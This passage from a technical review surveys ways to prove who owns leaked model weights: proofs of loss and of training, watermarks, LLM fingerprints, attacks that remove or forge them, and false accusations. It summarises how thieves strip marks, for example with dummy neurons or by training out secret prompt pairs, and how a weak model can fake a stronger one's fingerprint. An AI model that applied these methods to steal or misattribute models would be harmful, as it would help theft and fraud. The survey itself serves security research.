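*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the best indication of what is now feasible. The developer first commits to a model, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's loss on it. The paper estimates a proving time of 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens. The estimate adds up measurements of the separate operations on synthetic data, so a complete proof may take longer. The table also includes the paper's figures for two earlier systems, ZKAudit and Kaizen,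 which prove steps of training.

| System | What it proves | Model size | Proving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKROWNN | A secret mark in a public model | 670,000 | 45 s | 29 ms |
| ZKAudit | One training step | 3.5 million | 328 s | 6 ms |
| Kaizen | One training step | 10.1 million | 882 s | 130 ms |
| zkLLMPoT | A committed model's loss | 13 billion | 131 s | Under 500 ms |

Liang and colleagues' method takes another 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters to commit to the weights. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would take about a day and a half on one graphics processor, which is very little computation for a frontier developer.

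A proof of loss could serve as a confidential comparison. An examiner would pick several hundred fresh texts, the laboratory would prove its committed model's loss on each, and anyone could compute the leaked model's loss on the same texts. If the losses agreed closely on every text, the two models would almost certainly be the same, and reordering or rotating the weights couldn't hide the match. Liang and colleagues don't propose this use, and they warn against treating their certificate as a general guarantee of a model's provenance.

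Proving how someone trained a model takes far longer. At Kaizen's speed, a run of 500,000 steps would take 14 years to prove, even for a model with 10 million weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the time to about 17 seconds per step by covering only small add-on matrices called adapters. That makes proofs practical for fine-tuning, where 10,000 steps would take 47 hours, but these proofs can't show who trained the underlying model.

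### Training records as evidence of authorship

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes using a model's training history as evidence, because a thief with only the final weights doesn't have it. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, along with the settings and a list of the data used at each step, then encrypts this record for the verifier, signs it and gives it a public timestamp. In a dispute, the verifier repeats the stretches of training with the largest changes between checkpoints and checks that the resulting weights are close to the recorded ones.

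The verifier also has to check where training began. Otherwise a thief could fine-tune a stolen model for a few steps, record those steps accurately, and claim that the stolen weights were randomly generated. Jia and colleagues therefore require the starting weights either to look like draws from the stated random distribution or to come with their own training record.

The inventors of proof-of-learning argued that forging a training record would take at least as much work as training the model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, soon found a way that took less. Hardware rounds numbers slightly differently from run to run, so a verifier who repeats the training has to tolerate small differences. Zhang and colleagues made up a series of checkpoints so close together that each step fell within the tolerance, then altered the training data until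 training on it barely changed the model. For the starting weights, they drew random numbers and arranged them in the same order as the stolen weights, with the largest number where the largest weight was. The numbers had the right distribution for starting weights, but they were unusually close to the stolen weights.

Fang, Jia and colleagues showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) that a verifier could block this attack by requiring more frequent checkpoints. They then presented attacks that needed less computation and worked across different settings. For example, if the verifier checks only the largest changes, a forger can steer it towards genuine steps. They concluded that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better understanding of how training works, and suggested commitments as a promising direction.

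Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) took up that idea in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They hash every item of training data and use the hashes to calculate a random seed, which fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. This prevents a forger from choosing convenient starting weights. It also prevents them from adjusting the data to fit invented checkpoints, because changing one bit of the data changes the starting weights and the whole order.

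Their second test relies on the fact that models briefly remember what they have just seen. For a piece of training data $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, they measure

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on unseen data} - \text{loss on } d$$

In a real run, the model's memorization of $d$ is usually highest at the checkpoint immediately after it trained on $d$, and then gradually fades. Invented checkpoints don't have this peak. If a forger joins the end of one run to the start of another, the checkpoints after the join have their own peaks but show no fading memory of the data from before it. When run on 1% of the data, the tests take about 1.3% as much compute as training. Choi and colleagues tried them on models of up to a billion parameters. They don't claim that the tests are provably secure, and the method can miss small amounts of undisclosed data. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning,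 where the data doesn't exist in advance. That limitation may not matter much in a dispute about authorship, since a record of pretraining alone would be hard for a thief to produce.

More recent work removes the tolerance that forgers exploited. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.61-billion-parameter model in which every sum follows a fixed order and every random number depends only on its position. Anyone who repeats a step, even on different hardware, must therefore get exactly the same bits. The run ends in a single hash, and many auditors can share the work of checking it. *ReplayAudit* (2026) does something similar for fine-tuning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and it exactly reproduced all 2,100 steps it tested. A forger would now have to invent steps that lead to the stolen weights with every bit correct. The rule about the starting weights is still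 necessary, because a thief can train the stolen weights for a few more steps and record those steps honestly.

*PoLO* (2025) combines training records with watermarks by embedding a chain of marks during training, with each mark linked to the previous one by a hash. A verifier can then check the marks instead of repeating the training.

All these records describe the developer's own model, so if someone has modified the leaked copy, the developer still has to show that it came from that model. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found a way to do this using only the order of the training data. Models memorize later training data slightly better than earlier data, and some of this difference survives fine-tuning. The developer measures how likely the suspect model finds each training text and checks whether later texts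 tend to score higher. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model can show a correlation only by chance, and the probability of that is known exactly. With 100,000 texts, a correlation of just 0.02 would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tries.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the probability of getting such a result by chance was around one in 100 million or lower. Pythia-6.9B, a separately trained model from the same family, showed almost no correlation with the order of its sibling's training data, so the test can distinguish two similar models from one developer. The test uses only the model's outputs, so changes to the weights that leave those outputs the same don't affect it.

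The developer has to commit to the training order before the leak, because anyone with the leaked weights can sort texts by the likelihood the model assigns to each and present the result as the original order.

### When the developer won't help

Nearly all of this evidence depends on the developer's cooperation. Without it, outsiders can still use a plain hash the developer published earlier, or a valid signature that leaked with the files. A court or regulator might be able to open a copy held in escrow. A business partner that received the weights may have kept hashes or access logs. If customers can use the developer's model, anyone can compare its answers with the leaked model's, although similar behaviour could also come from distillation.

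The leaker may have evidence too. If the leak includes a series of checkpoints and the training data used between them, outsiders can repeat some of the steps. A convincing history of an expensive training run would be very difficult to fake. Such a history would show that someone trained the model, but the developer's name on the records could still be false.

A laboratory's refusal to cooperate doesn't prove that the files are genuine, since an honest laboratory may not want to spend time on every rumour or risk exposing its weights. The risk of exposure will become a less convincing excuse as confidential comparison becomes easier. A laboratory can confirm a leak by showing that one of its models matches the files. Ruling out a leak is harder, because the laboratory has to show that none of its models or checkpoints matches, and outsiders have no complete list of what it has trained.

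## Experiments that try to remove marks from models

If a developer embedded a mark in its weights before a leak, it has another way to recognise them, provided that nobody has removed the mark. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, were, as far as they knew, the first to embed a watermark in a neural network. They used an image classifier whose layers consist of filters, small grids of weights that slide across a picture. Averaging all the filters in one layer gives a list of numbers $w$ that doesn't depend on the filters' order. The key is a matrix $X$ of random numbers with one row for each bit, and bit $j$ is 1 if $\sum_i X_{ji} w_i$ is at least zero. During training, an extra penalty pushes each sum to the correct side of zero:

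$$E(w) = E_0(w) + \lambda E_R(w)$$

Here $E_0$ is the ordinary loss, $E_R$ is large when bits are wrong or only just right, and $\lambda$ controls how much $E_R$ counts. Uchida and colleagues wrote 256 bits into a layer of 36,864 weights. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the network's error was 7.97% with the mark and 8.04% without it. When they instead forced the bits into a trained network without retraining it, getting every bit right raised the error to 10.57%. Many settings of a network's weights work about equally well, and training can find one that carries the mark.

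Fine-tuning caused no bit errors, even with a different set of pictures. Deleting the smallest 65% of the layer's weights also caused none, and deleting 80% flipped only two bits. Neither test used any knowledge of the mark. Adding a second 256-bit mark to the same layer did more damage, flipping 30.9% of the first mark's bits, or about 79. This garbled the message, but the mark still identified the network. An unrelated network would get about 128 bits wrong, and by the coin-toss calculation it would get as few as 79 wrong less than once in a billion tries.

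Uchida and colleagues also warned that someone might restructure a network without changing its outputs, and they left that problem for later.

### Eleven schemes tested together

Researchers who proposed new marks usually tested them against only a few attacks. In *SoK: How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) rebuilt eleven schemes and tested them against many more. They used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has over a million larger photographs in 1,000 categories. Their attacker knows the scheme and the network's architecture but not the key. An attack succeeds if the detector no longer finds the mark and the network's accuracy falls by at most five percentage points.

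None of the eleven schemes was robust. On CIFAR-10, the best attacks lowered accuracy by less than one point. On ImageNet, they lowered it by at most two points for ten of the schemes and three for the eleventh. The mark of Uchida and colleagues survived every attack that modified the weights except one, which Lukas and colleagues had designed against marks of this type.

No single attack removed all the marks on ImageNet, but a combination did. The attacker takes a network already trained for another task and trains it to imitate the stolen one, using slightly blurred versions of the stolen network's answers. The imitation step took 23 hours on one graphics processor and cost about $10, compared with 100 hours and $43 for training a network from scratch. It also needed at least 500,000 suitable pictures, which the attacker didn't have to label.

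That attack is a form of distillation, so it matters less for leaked weights. More worryingly, attacks on the stolen weights themselves removed every mark on CIFAR-10 and all but one on ImageNet.

Most of the original papers didn't explain how to set a detection threshold. Lukas and colleagues therefore tried 100 random keys on 20 or 30 unmarked networks and chose thresholds that about 5% of unmarked networks would pass. A mark fails this test only when it has nearly vanished, so one that passes might still be far too weak to justify accusing anyone.

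### Units that do nothing

Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, carried out the kind of restructuring that Uchida and colleagues had feared. They add "dummy neurons", hidden units that together leave the output unchanged. The small network from the earlier example shows how this works. It had two units, and the version below has five:

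| Unit | Weight for $a$ | Weight for $b$ | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the original first unit | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rest of the original first unit | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Original second unit | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Added | 2 | −1 | 5 |
| Added | 2 | −1 | −5 |

With $a = b = 1$, the units produce 4, 4, 1, 1 and 1, and the output is $2 + 6 + 1 + 5 - 5 = 9$, as before. The two parts of the first unit add up to the original, and the last two units always cancel. Without any training, data or knowledge of the mark, an attacker can do this throughout a network, then reorder and rescale the units to disguise the additions.

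Yan and colleagues attacked nine published watermarking schemes in networks that classified, generated or captioned images. The attack did not change any network's performance. Eight of the nine detectors could not run afterwards, because the attack had changed the shape of the marked layer and the key no longer fit it. The designers of those eight had assumed that a suspect network would have the same structure as the marked one.

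A crash is easy to fix, so Yan and colleagues gave the detectors a fallback that discards the units with the smallest weights until the layer fits. Most of the marks were still unreadable, usually after the attacker had added fewer than 5% more units. One scheme, which hides a QR code in the pattern of pruned weights, resisted the attack better once its detector could handle the change in size.

A verifier who knows about the attack can undo part of it. Adding dummy neurons leaves groups of neurons with proportional input weights, and merging these groups layer by layer removes all the dummy neurons. But the verifier still doesn't know the original scale of the weights, and all nine marks remained unreadable. Yan and colleagues explain that a verifier with the original marked model can also restore the order and scale, and so recover the mark. However, matching the neurons already identifies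 the model, so the mark is then useful only for tracing a copy.

The attack leaves the small network's invariants unchanged. For input $a$, the sum of input weight times output weight is still $1.5 + 4.5 - 1 + 10 - 10 = 5$, and for $b$ it is still 4. None of the nine schemes reads its mark from invariants like these. A mark hidden in them would probably resist these dummy neurons, although a more inventive attacker might disturb it in other ways.

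### Noise and secret answers in language models

Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, mark a language model by adding a small secret random amount to each weight in one matrix of one layer. To test a text $y$, the developer calculates how its log-probability would change if each of those weights moved slightly. The score measures how well these slopes line up with the secret noise $\xi$, whose standard deviation is $\sigma$:

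$$\psi = \frac{\xi \cdot \nabla \log p(y)}{\sigma\,\lVert \nabla \log p(y) \rVert}$$

If the text is independent of the key, $\psi$ follows a standard normal distribution, so the false positive rate is exact, which is rare among these methods. Block and colleagues tested the mark on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5 Mini. The marked Llama model solved 61.1% of a set of school maths problems, against 63.0% for the unmarked one, and the other two models did slightly better with the mark. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

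Block and colleagues say they want to mark the text rather than the model, and their main robustness tests alter the text, for example by translating it into French and back. Even so, reordering, rotating or padding leaked weights doesn't affect the score, because the developer calculates the slopes on its own copy of the model. A verifier can also generate as much text from the leaked model as the test needs. Fine-tuning is a bigger worry, because it badly weakened text detection for the bias mark that Gloaguen and colleagues tested.

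In another version, Block and colleagues added noise only to the directions in the matrix that matter least, which let them add much more of it without harming the model. That is probably a poor choice for a model that might leak, because a thief can also overwrite those directions without harming the model.

A developer can also train a model to give particular answers to secret prompts. Papers usually call this kind of watermark a "fingerprint". In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) use natural questions as the prompts, so that a thief can't easily spot them, and choose answers that are sensible but unusual. Asked for the official language of Germany, a marked model might answer "Deutsch" instead of "German". To choose an answer, they rank the possible next tokens by probability, skip the most likely ones, which together make up 80%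 of the probability, and pick at random from the next three.

Llama 3.1 8B could hold 24,576 pairs of prompts and secret answers with little effect on its benchmark scores. Earlier methods with natural prompts seriously damaged the model beyond about 256 pairs. After fine-tuning on a standard set of instructions, the model still gave the secret answer to more than 60% of 8,192 prompts. There was the usual trade-off between how many pairs survived and how well the model performed. With 1,024 pairs, 77% survived when the training included steps to protect the model's quality, and its benchmark score was 61.1. Without those steps, 97% survived, but the score fell to 58.0.

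Losing 40% of the pairs isn't a problem for identification. If the verifier tests $M$ prompts and at least $m$ answers match, and the developer chose each answer at random from $k$ candidates, then

$$\text{false positive rate} \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2}{M}\left(m - \frac{M}{k}\right)^2\right)$$

With $k = 3$, 60 matches out of 100 would happen by chance at most once in 1.5 million tries. The developer should assume that a thief learns every prompt used in a test. With 8,192 pairs, the developer could run about 80 tests of 100 prompts each without reusing a prompt.

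To mark each copy differently, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues give each one a random selection of the pairs. In a simulation with 2,048 copies, three recipients pooled their copies and compared the models' answers before replying. The developer could almost always identify at least one of the three if there were more than 2,048 pairs in total, or about 500 in each copy. The number of pairs needed to guarantee this rises very steeply with the number of colluders, but so does the cost of running their models together.

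### Attackers who know the method

Ordinary fine-tuning is a mild test, because the person doing it isn't trying to remove anything. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) considers a dishonest host who runs the stolen model as a service. The paper finds a weak point in each of ten recent schemes and builds an attack around it. The attacks completely defeated all ten schemes and left the models highly useful to customers. Several of the researchers had also worked on the 24,576 pairs, so the results can't be dismissed as rivals treating each other's methods unfairly.

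*iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that the thief has the weights and controls the service, while a judge can only send prompts and read the replies. The thief can delete a word from each reply. If the owner reveals a secret pair in court, the thief can pass it to an accomplice, who trains it out of another copy. Attacks like these reduced the success rates of two earlier methods, WLM and IF, to zero.

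In iSeal, a small network set up from a secret key scrambles ordinary text into gibberish, and the owner trains the language model to unscramble it. The judge accepts a reply that is close to the original text, and an error-correcting code repairs some of the changes a thief might make. Xiong and colleagues report a success rate of 100% on 12 models with up to 13 billion parameters, against more than ten attacks. Embedding the mark in the largest model took five minutes on one graphics processor. The cost in quality varied a good deal, as these scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, show:

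| Model | Unmarked | WLM | IF | iSeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 59% | 49% | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 13B | 60% | 49% | 49% | 59% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 50% | 49% | 55% |
| Amber 7B | 54% | 48% | 50% | 53% |

A company would find it hard to accept a nine-point loss on Mistral. The 100% also might not last. A host could refuse prompts that look like gibberish, which is why the other method uses natural questions. The forgetting attack assumes that the thief has seen one pair. The scrambling network is linear in most of the experiments, so someone who collected enough pairs could probably work out how it scrambles text.

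Many of these attacks, such as deleting words from replies, work only when the thief keeps the model behind an API. If the weights are online, the verifier can download them, run the model and read its replies before anyone tampers with them. The thief then has to build any defence into the weights, for example by training the model to forget a known pair of prompt and reply.

### From small models to frontier ones

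The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion parameters, and most of the attacks on marks in the weights used far smaller image classifiers. Lukas and colleagues found that robustness didn't carry over reliably even between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, though marks were generally harder to remove from the ImageNet ones.

More weights give a developer more room for a mark. When Uchida and colleagues moved their mark to a layer whose averaged filter had four times as many numbers, a second mark flipped only 0.4% of the first mark's bits instead of 30.9%. Model size had a less consistent effect on secret answers. The 8-billion-parameter Llama kept more of its 8,192 pairs than the 1-billion-parameter one, but with 1,024 pairs the smaller models kept more.

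Size also makes some attacks much more expensive. The imitation attack on ImageNet took 23% as long as training from scratch. At the same proportion of its reported training cost, imitating GPT-4 would cost about $18 million, which few thieves could pay. But adding dummy neurons takes only simple arithmetic on the file, so it would be cheap at any size. A developer can't assume that a mark is safe just because the model was expensive to train. Marks that depend on the exact layout of the weights seem a poor choice at frontier scale unless the developer keeps the original weights and is willing to use them.

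### When the test finds no mark

A missing mark can mean that the files are unrelated to the developer, that someone removed the mark, or that the leaked checkpoint dates from before the developer added it. A negative result proves more if the mark would usually survive in a real leak.

Suppose that a claimed leak is as likely to be real as fake, and that the test almost never gives a false positive. If the mark survives in 98% of real leaks, a negative result lowers the chance that this one is real from 50% to 2%. If it survives in 60%, the chance falls only to 29%. If every thief removes it, the chance stays at 50%. Nobody knows how often marks survive in real leaks of frontier models, and the experiments can't measure it, because it depends on whether thieves bother to attack the mark.

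People's motives give some indication of whether they would try to remove a mark. An uploader who wants people to believe the files are a famous laboratory's secret model has little reason to remove the laboratory's mark, so its absence counts against the claim. But an uploader whose copy has its own unique mark has a strong reason to remove that mark. A company that sells access to a stolen model and says it trained the model itself also has a strong reason to remove the original developer's mark, so a missing mark is weak evidence of the company's innocence.

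Sometimes the attack leaves behind units that always cancel each other. These make the model larger and slower for no benefit, so a verifier who finds them has good reason to suspect that someone disguised the file, but can't tell from them whose model it was.

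## Experiments that forge ownership claims

A rival who can't remove a developer's mark can still present a competing one. Craver and colleagues showed this for images in 1998, and Fan, Ng and Chan tried it on neural networks in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* (2019). They started with the method of Uchida and colleagues, in which a secret matrix turns a layer's averaged weights into a string of bits. They froze the weights of a marked image classifier, chose a new 256-bit message and adjusted a matrix until it produced that message from the weights. This took 50 seconds, 2.5% of the network's training time, and used no training data. The detector read every forged bit correctly, even after they fine-tuned the network for other tasks.

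They could have done it faster with the sign-flipping trick that works on GradSigns. Their forged matrix looked almost the same as the real one. Its sums were distributed differently from the real matrix's, so a judge who examined the sums might notice, but the published test uses only their signs.

Fan and colleagues also forged evidence of ownership for a method that trains a network to give wrong labels to a secret set of pictures, called a trigger set. They added faint noise to ordinary pictures and adjusted it until the network gave each one a label they had picked at random. This took 100 seconds and worked for every picture. After the network was fine-tuned for another task, it still gave the chosen labels to 25.0% of the real trigger pictures and 27.8% of the forged ones.

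### Passports

Fan and colleagues argued that a rival can always forge a mark if the network works equally well whichever mark someone presents. They therefore designed networks that work well only with the right evidence. Many networks multiply the output of each filter by a scale factor $\gamma$ and add a bias $\beta$, and ordinary training learns both numbers directly. A "passport layer" instead calculates them from the layer's filters $W$ and a secret input $P$, the passport:

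$$\gamma = \mathrm{Avg}(W * P_\gamma), \qquad \beta = \mathrm{Avg}(W * P_\beta)$$

The star means sliding the filter across the passport, and Avg means averaging the results. The wrong passport gives the wrong scale factors, which should ruin the network's performance. The signs of the scale factors also encode the owner's signature, one bit per filter.

With the right passport, AlexNet and ResNet-18 classified 90.9% and 94.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. With random passports, they did about as well as guessing. Fan and colleagues then gave a forger all the training data. The forger used ordinary training to search for substitute factors while keeping the other weights fixed. The highest accuracy this reached was 84% for AlexNet and 70% for ResNet-18. Fan and colleagues counted a passport as valid only if it lowered accuracy by at most 3 percentage points for AlexNet or 20 for ResNet-18.

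An owner can distribute the passport with the model or keep it private and attach the passport layers only in a dispute. Distributing it makes little sense for a model that might leak, because anyone who got a working copy would get the passport too. Keeping it private more than doubled the training time of both networks, which would be a very large increase for a frontier developer.

*Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes* (2023) describes how Chen, Tian and colleagues broke the passport defence. To check whether other good scale factors existed, they first initialized 64 factors with various combinations of $+1$ and $-1$ and retrained with all the data. Accuracy stayed close to the original 94.7%, although only about 60% of the signs matched the owner's, compared with 50% for random signs.

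Substitutes therefore existed, but a forger still had to find them. Scale factors rarely change sign during ordinary training. Fan and colleagues attributed this to a factor near zero switching off its filter, so that training does little to push the factor past zero. Chen and colleagues got around this by passing all of a layer's factors through a small extra network, which could move many of them across zero together. A forger can normally work back from the new factors to a passport, because the factors depend linearly on the passport, which usually contains many more numbers than there are factors.

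| Network and task | Accuracy with the real passport | Accuracy with the forged one | Signature bits that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 5 passport layers, CIFAR-10 | 88.9% | 88.2% | 80% |
| ResNet-18, 18 passport layers, CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 92.1% | 47% |
| ResNet-18, 10 passport layers, CIFAR-10, new pictures only | 93.1% | 92.2% | 92% |
| ResNet-18, 10 passport layers, Caltech-256 | 55.4% | 47.9% | Not given |

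The forger had a tenth of the owner's training pictures in every row except the third, where the forger had 10,000 similar pictures but none of the owner's. Chen and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as less than 2%, but it was 2.7 points with 18 passport layers and 7.6 points on Caltech-256, a harder set of pictures. Every forgery in the table would still satisfy the limits that Fan and colleagues had set.

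The defence failed because Fan and colleagues had shown only that one search method didn't find a substitute. Their proof that passports resist forgery assumes that any forged passport damages performance, which was the point in dispute. Many settings of a network perform equally well, so a developer can add a mark with little loss of performance, and a forger can find a second passport for the same reason.

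Chen and colleagues suggest using a secret key to choose where the passport layers go. In their tests, a forger could easily find these layers because they lacked scale factors. Their extra network also let them write new signatures into networks marked by three other methods, including Uchida and colleagues' method. Every new bit was readable, and accuracy fell by 0.15 to 0.61 points.

### Evidence that fits other people's models

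A rival may not need the disputed weights to forge a claim. Liu and Zhang studied an accuser who prepares false evidence before the suspect's model exists. The accuser gives a judge a model, a trigger set with its expected labels, and a dated commitment to both. The judge checks that the accuser's model and the suspect's model both produce those labels, and that the commitment is older than any the suspect has made.

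An honest accuser uses pictures that unrelated models would label differently. A dishonest one looks for pictures that they would all get wrong in the same way:

1. Train a model, along with several helper models for the same task.
2. Choose 100 pictures and alter each one slightly until the models agree on a wrong label. Liu and Zhang allowed changes of up to 16 steps per pixel.
3. Commit to the model and the altered pictures, then wait for someone else to release a model.

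Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples. Ones that fool several models often fool others that perform the same task, including models that unrelated developers train later. The judge sees two models make the same unusual mistakes and wrongly concludes that one came from the other.

Liu and Zhang surveyed 16 ownership schemes and attacked six. Each score in the table is the percentage of trigger pictures that count in the accuser's favour, except for dataset inference, whose score is a scaled measure of statistical effect. The middle threshold is the average score of known copies and unrelated models. The strict threshold is the lowest score among the known copies. The CIFAR-10 figures are for the hardest case, in which the accuser and the suspect used different architectures and different pictures. Rekognition is Amazon's commercial image-analysis service, and the accuser knew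 nothing about how Amazon had trained it.

| Scheme and the owner's evidence | False claim, CIFAR-10 | Middle threshold | Strict threshold | False claim, Rekognition | Middle threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi: unrelated pictures with wrong labels | 94.3 | 29.0 | 48.0 | 68.4 | 42.4 |
| EWE: ordinary pictures with an added pattern | 69.3 | 32.9 | 64.0 | 68.0 | 2.9 |
| Li: pictures with a hidden pattern | 94.3 | 61.5 | 100.0 | 68.4 | 55.5 |
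| DAWN: wrong answers given to some customers | 69.3 | 38.5 | 76.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 |
| Lukas: adversarial examples for the owner's model | 94.3 | 57.5 | 87.0 | 68.4 | 28.5 |
| Dataset inference: unusual certainty about training data | 100.0 | 81.4 | 72.8 | 99.9 | 14.1 |

Every false claim passed the middle threshold, and all six claims against Rekognition also passed the strict one. Liu and Zhang write that only the Li scheme resisted false claims at the strict threshold, but their figures show that DAWN did too in this CIFAR-10 test. The Li scheme's success isn't very useful, because a real thief could escape a threshold of 100% by changing a single answer.

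The attack also took little compute. On CIFAR-10, the accuser trained ten helper models at 18 minutes each and spent about 14 minutes altering the pictures, a total of a little over three hours on one graphics processor. An accuser whose own model was only 75.0% accurate could still pass every scheme's middle threshold against a model that was 86.3% accurate.

Early commitments don't stop this, because a dishonest accuser can make one too. The date proves that the pictures are older than the suspect's model, but not that the accuser chose them honestly. A developer whose own commitment is older is safe, but nobody can commit to a model before training it, and an accuser may have committed to the pictures years earlier.

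### Remedies for false accusations

A judge can train several independent models and try the trigger set on them. If the test flags these models too, the evidence is worthless. An accuser who brings repeated disputes might learn enough about the judge's models to prepare pictures that don't flag them, so Liu and Zhang suggest limiting the number of disputes or charging for them.

The judge could instead choose the trigger set. For a watermark, the owner would then have to get one from the judge before releasing each model, even if no dispute ever follows. For a fingerprint, the judge can wait until there is a dispute. An accuser could also prove cryptographically that they followed the rules, but for a watermark the proof couldn't cover how they picked the pictures. For a fingerprint, it would have to cover the training of the accuser's model, which would take far too much computation.

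Developers can also train their models to resist adversarial examples. In Liu and Zhang's test, this cut the false claim's score from 94.3% to 32.5%, which was still above the middle threshold for the Adi scheme. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

Language models may have the same weakness. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues calculate the false positive rate for their secret questions by assuming that the developer picked each unusual answer at random. A dishonest accuser could instead commit to questions that most language models answer in the same unusual way. A judge could expose this by putting the questions to a dozen unrelated open models, which requires no training. The rules could also require a one-way function to pick the answers. Xu and colleagues describe FIT-Print as a response to false claims.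 It makes the owner aim for a specific signature instead of using whatever answers the model gives.

Someone accused of copying can forge evidence as well. *Forging the Unforgeable* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied datasets whose owners had hidden a pattern in some pictures, so that any model trained on the data would react to it. The accused finds the marked pictures and trains a small network to make a different-looking pattern with the same effect. Across six marking methods, the forged patterns gave statistical evidence at least as strong as the real ones, so the accused can argue that the owner's pattern proves nothing. An early commitment by the owner would defeat this forgery.

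### NeuralMark

Liu and Zhang left out marks embedded in the weights because they considered them too easy to remove. Yao and colleagues designed NeuralMark to make such marks harder to forge and to overwrite. The owner draws a random matrix $K$ as the key and hashes it to get a 256-bit mark $b$. The owner then lines up repeated copies of $b$ with a layer's weights and selects the weights that fall on a 1. For the image models, Yao and colleagues repeat this selection four times, which leaves about a sixteenth of the weights. They average these weights in blocks to get a shorter list, $\tilde w$. Training adjusts the weights so that the signs of $\tilde w K$ match the bits of $b$.

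To check a model, a verifier hashes the key, repeats the selection and counts the matching bits. At least 227 of the 256 must match, which would happen by chance less than once in $2^{128}$ tries. A rival can't choose a message and then fit a matrix to it, because any change to the matrix changes both the message and which weights are selected.

Yao and colleagues forged keys that matched perfectly for Uchida and colleagues' method and for a newer one. Against NeuralMark, they tried ten random forgeries, which matched about 49% of the bits, roughly what guessing would produce. This test gives little evidence of whether NeuralMark would resist a rival who designs the key carefully.

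A rival has some freedom, because the hash fixes the mark but not the matrix. Suppose that the owner selects weights only once and that the averaging blocks line up with the repeats of the mark. Each averaged number is then proportional to a weighted sum of the mark's own bits:

$$\tilde w_t \propto \sum_{i=1}^{256} b_i\, S_{ti}$$

Here $S_{ti}$ is the sum of the weights in block $t$ that line up with bit $i$. With 256 or more blocks, a rival can normally solve for a matrix whose $j$th output is proportional to $b_j - n_1/256$, where $n_1$ is the number of 1s in the mark. This output is positive when $b_j$ is 1 and negative when it is 0. The matrix therefore reads out the correct mark whatever the hash turns out to be, and the rival has forged a key without searching.

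Selecting four times scrambles this relationship, so the trick doesn't carry over directly. But the figure of $2^{128}$ is right only if the output is independent of the mark, and the method makes them related. Generating the matrix from a short seed with a one-way function would prevent the rival from designing it.

The overwriting results are more convincing. In these tests a rival trained the marked layer of a ResNet-18 for another 100 passes through the data while embedding a second mark. When the rival's mark had 1,000 times the usual strength, NeuralMark kept all its bits, while the mark of Uchida and colleagues matched at only 53.9%, close to chance. Faster training did more damage:

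| Rival's learning rate | Original NeuralMark bits still correct | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100% | 93.7% |
| 0.005 | 99.6% | 91.8% |
| 0.01 | 92.2% | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 50.8% | 75.2% |

The rival's mark was perfectly readable in all of these runs, so the file could end up with two valid marks. Yao and colleagues count this as a failed attack because the developer can give a trusted verifier an unpublished copy that contains only the original mark. The mark in the leaked file therefore can't settle the dispute by itself.

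Yao and colleagues embedded the mark in 13 kinds of network, but the largest language model was GPT-2 Medium, which has roughly 350 million weights. They trained the language models with small adapters, according to an earlier version of their paper. They tested forging and overwriting on image classifiers. None of their attacks reordered the weights. Reordering would scramble the mark until a verifier used the original model to restore the weights' order.

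### Claiming a real model or framing a developer

A rival who wants credit for a leaked model can fit a key or find a substitute passport using only the leaked files. Both forgeries fail if the judge requires a commitment to the key or passport made before the leak.

The accuser in Liu and Zhang's study can meet that condition but relies on a judge who looks only at answers. When the leaked weights are public, the judge can compare them with the weights of the accuser's own model, and independently trained models will normally look unrelated. The accuser could still allege that the developer distilled the leaked model from the accuser's, which a comparison of weights can't rule out. *SELF* compares attention weights without test inputs, so an accuser has no questions or pictures to prepare, but a match doesn't show which model came first.

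Xiong and colleagues argue that marks added during training are safer than intrinsic fingerprints, because anyone who has the weights can calculate a fingerprint and claim it. They also say that a thief can read the base model but can't change it, and so can't add a competing mark. That is true of the developer's copy, but a thief can mark a stolen copy and upload it as the original, and people who have seen only the upload can't tell it from the original.

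Framing a developer is harder, because a hoaxer can't choose the key. But Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a hoaxer who has learned the developer's key could write a chosen signature into someone else's network with very little loss of accuracy.

Tests of a model's behaviour are easier to fool. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) examines how a company could train a weak language model to show a stronger model's fingerprint, then charge customers for the stronger model. A hoaxer could try the same method to pass off an open model as a laboratory's secret one. Comparing the supposedly leaked weights with the open model's weights could expose the hoax even if the laboratory refused to help.

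## Tests that recognise a model without an embedded mark

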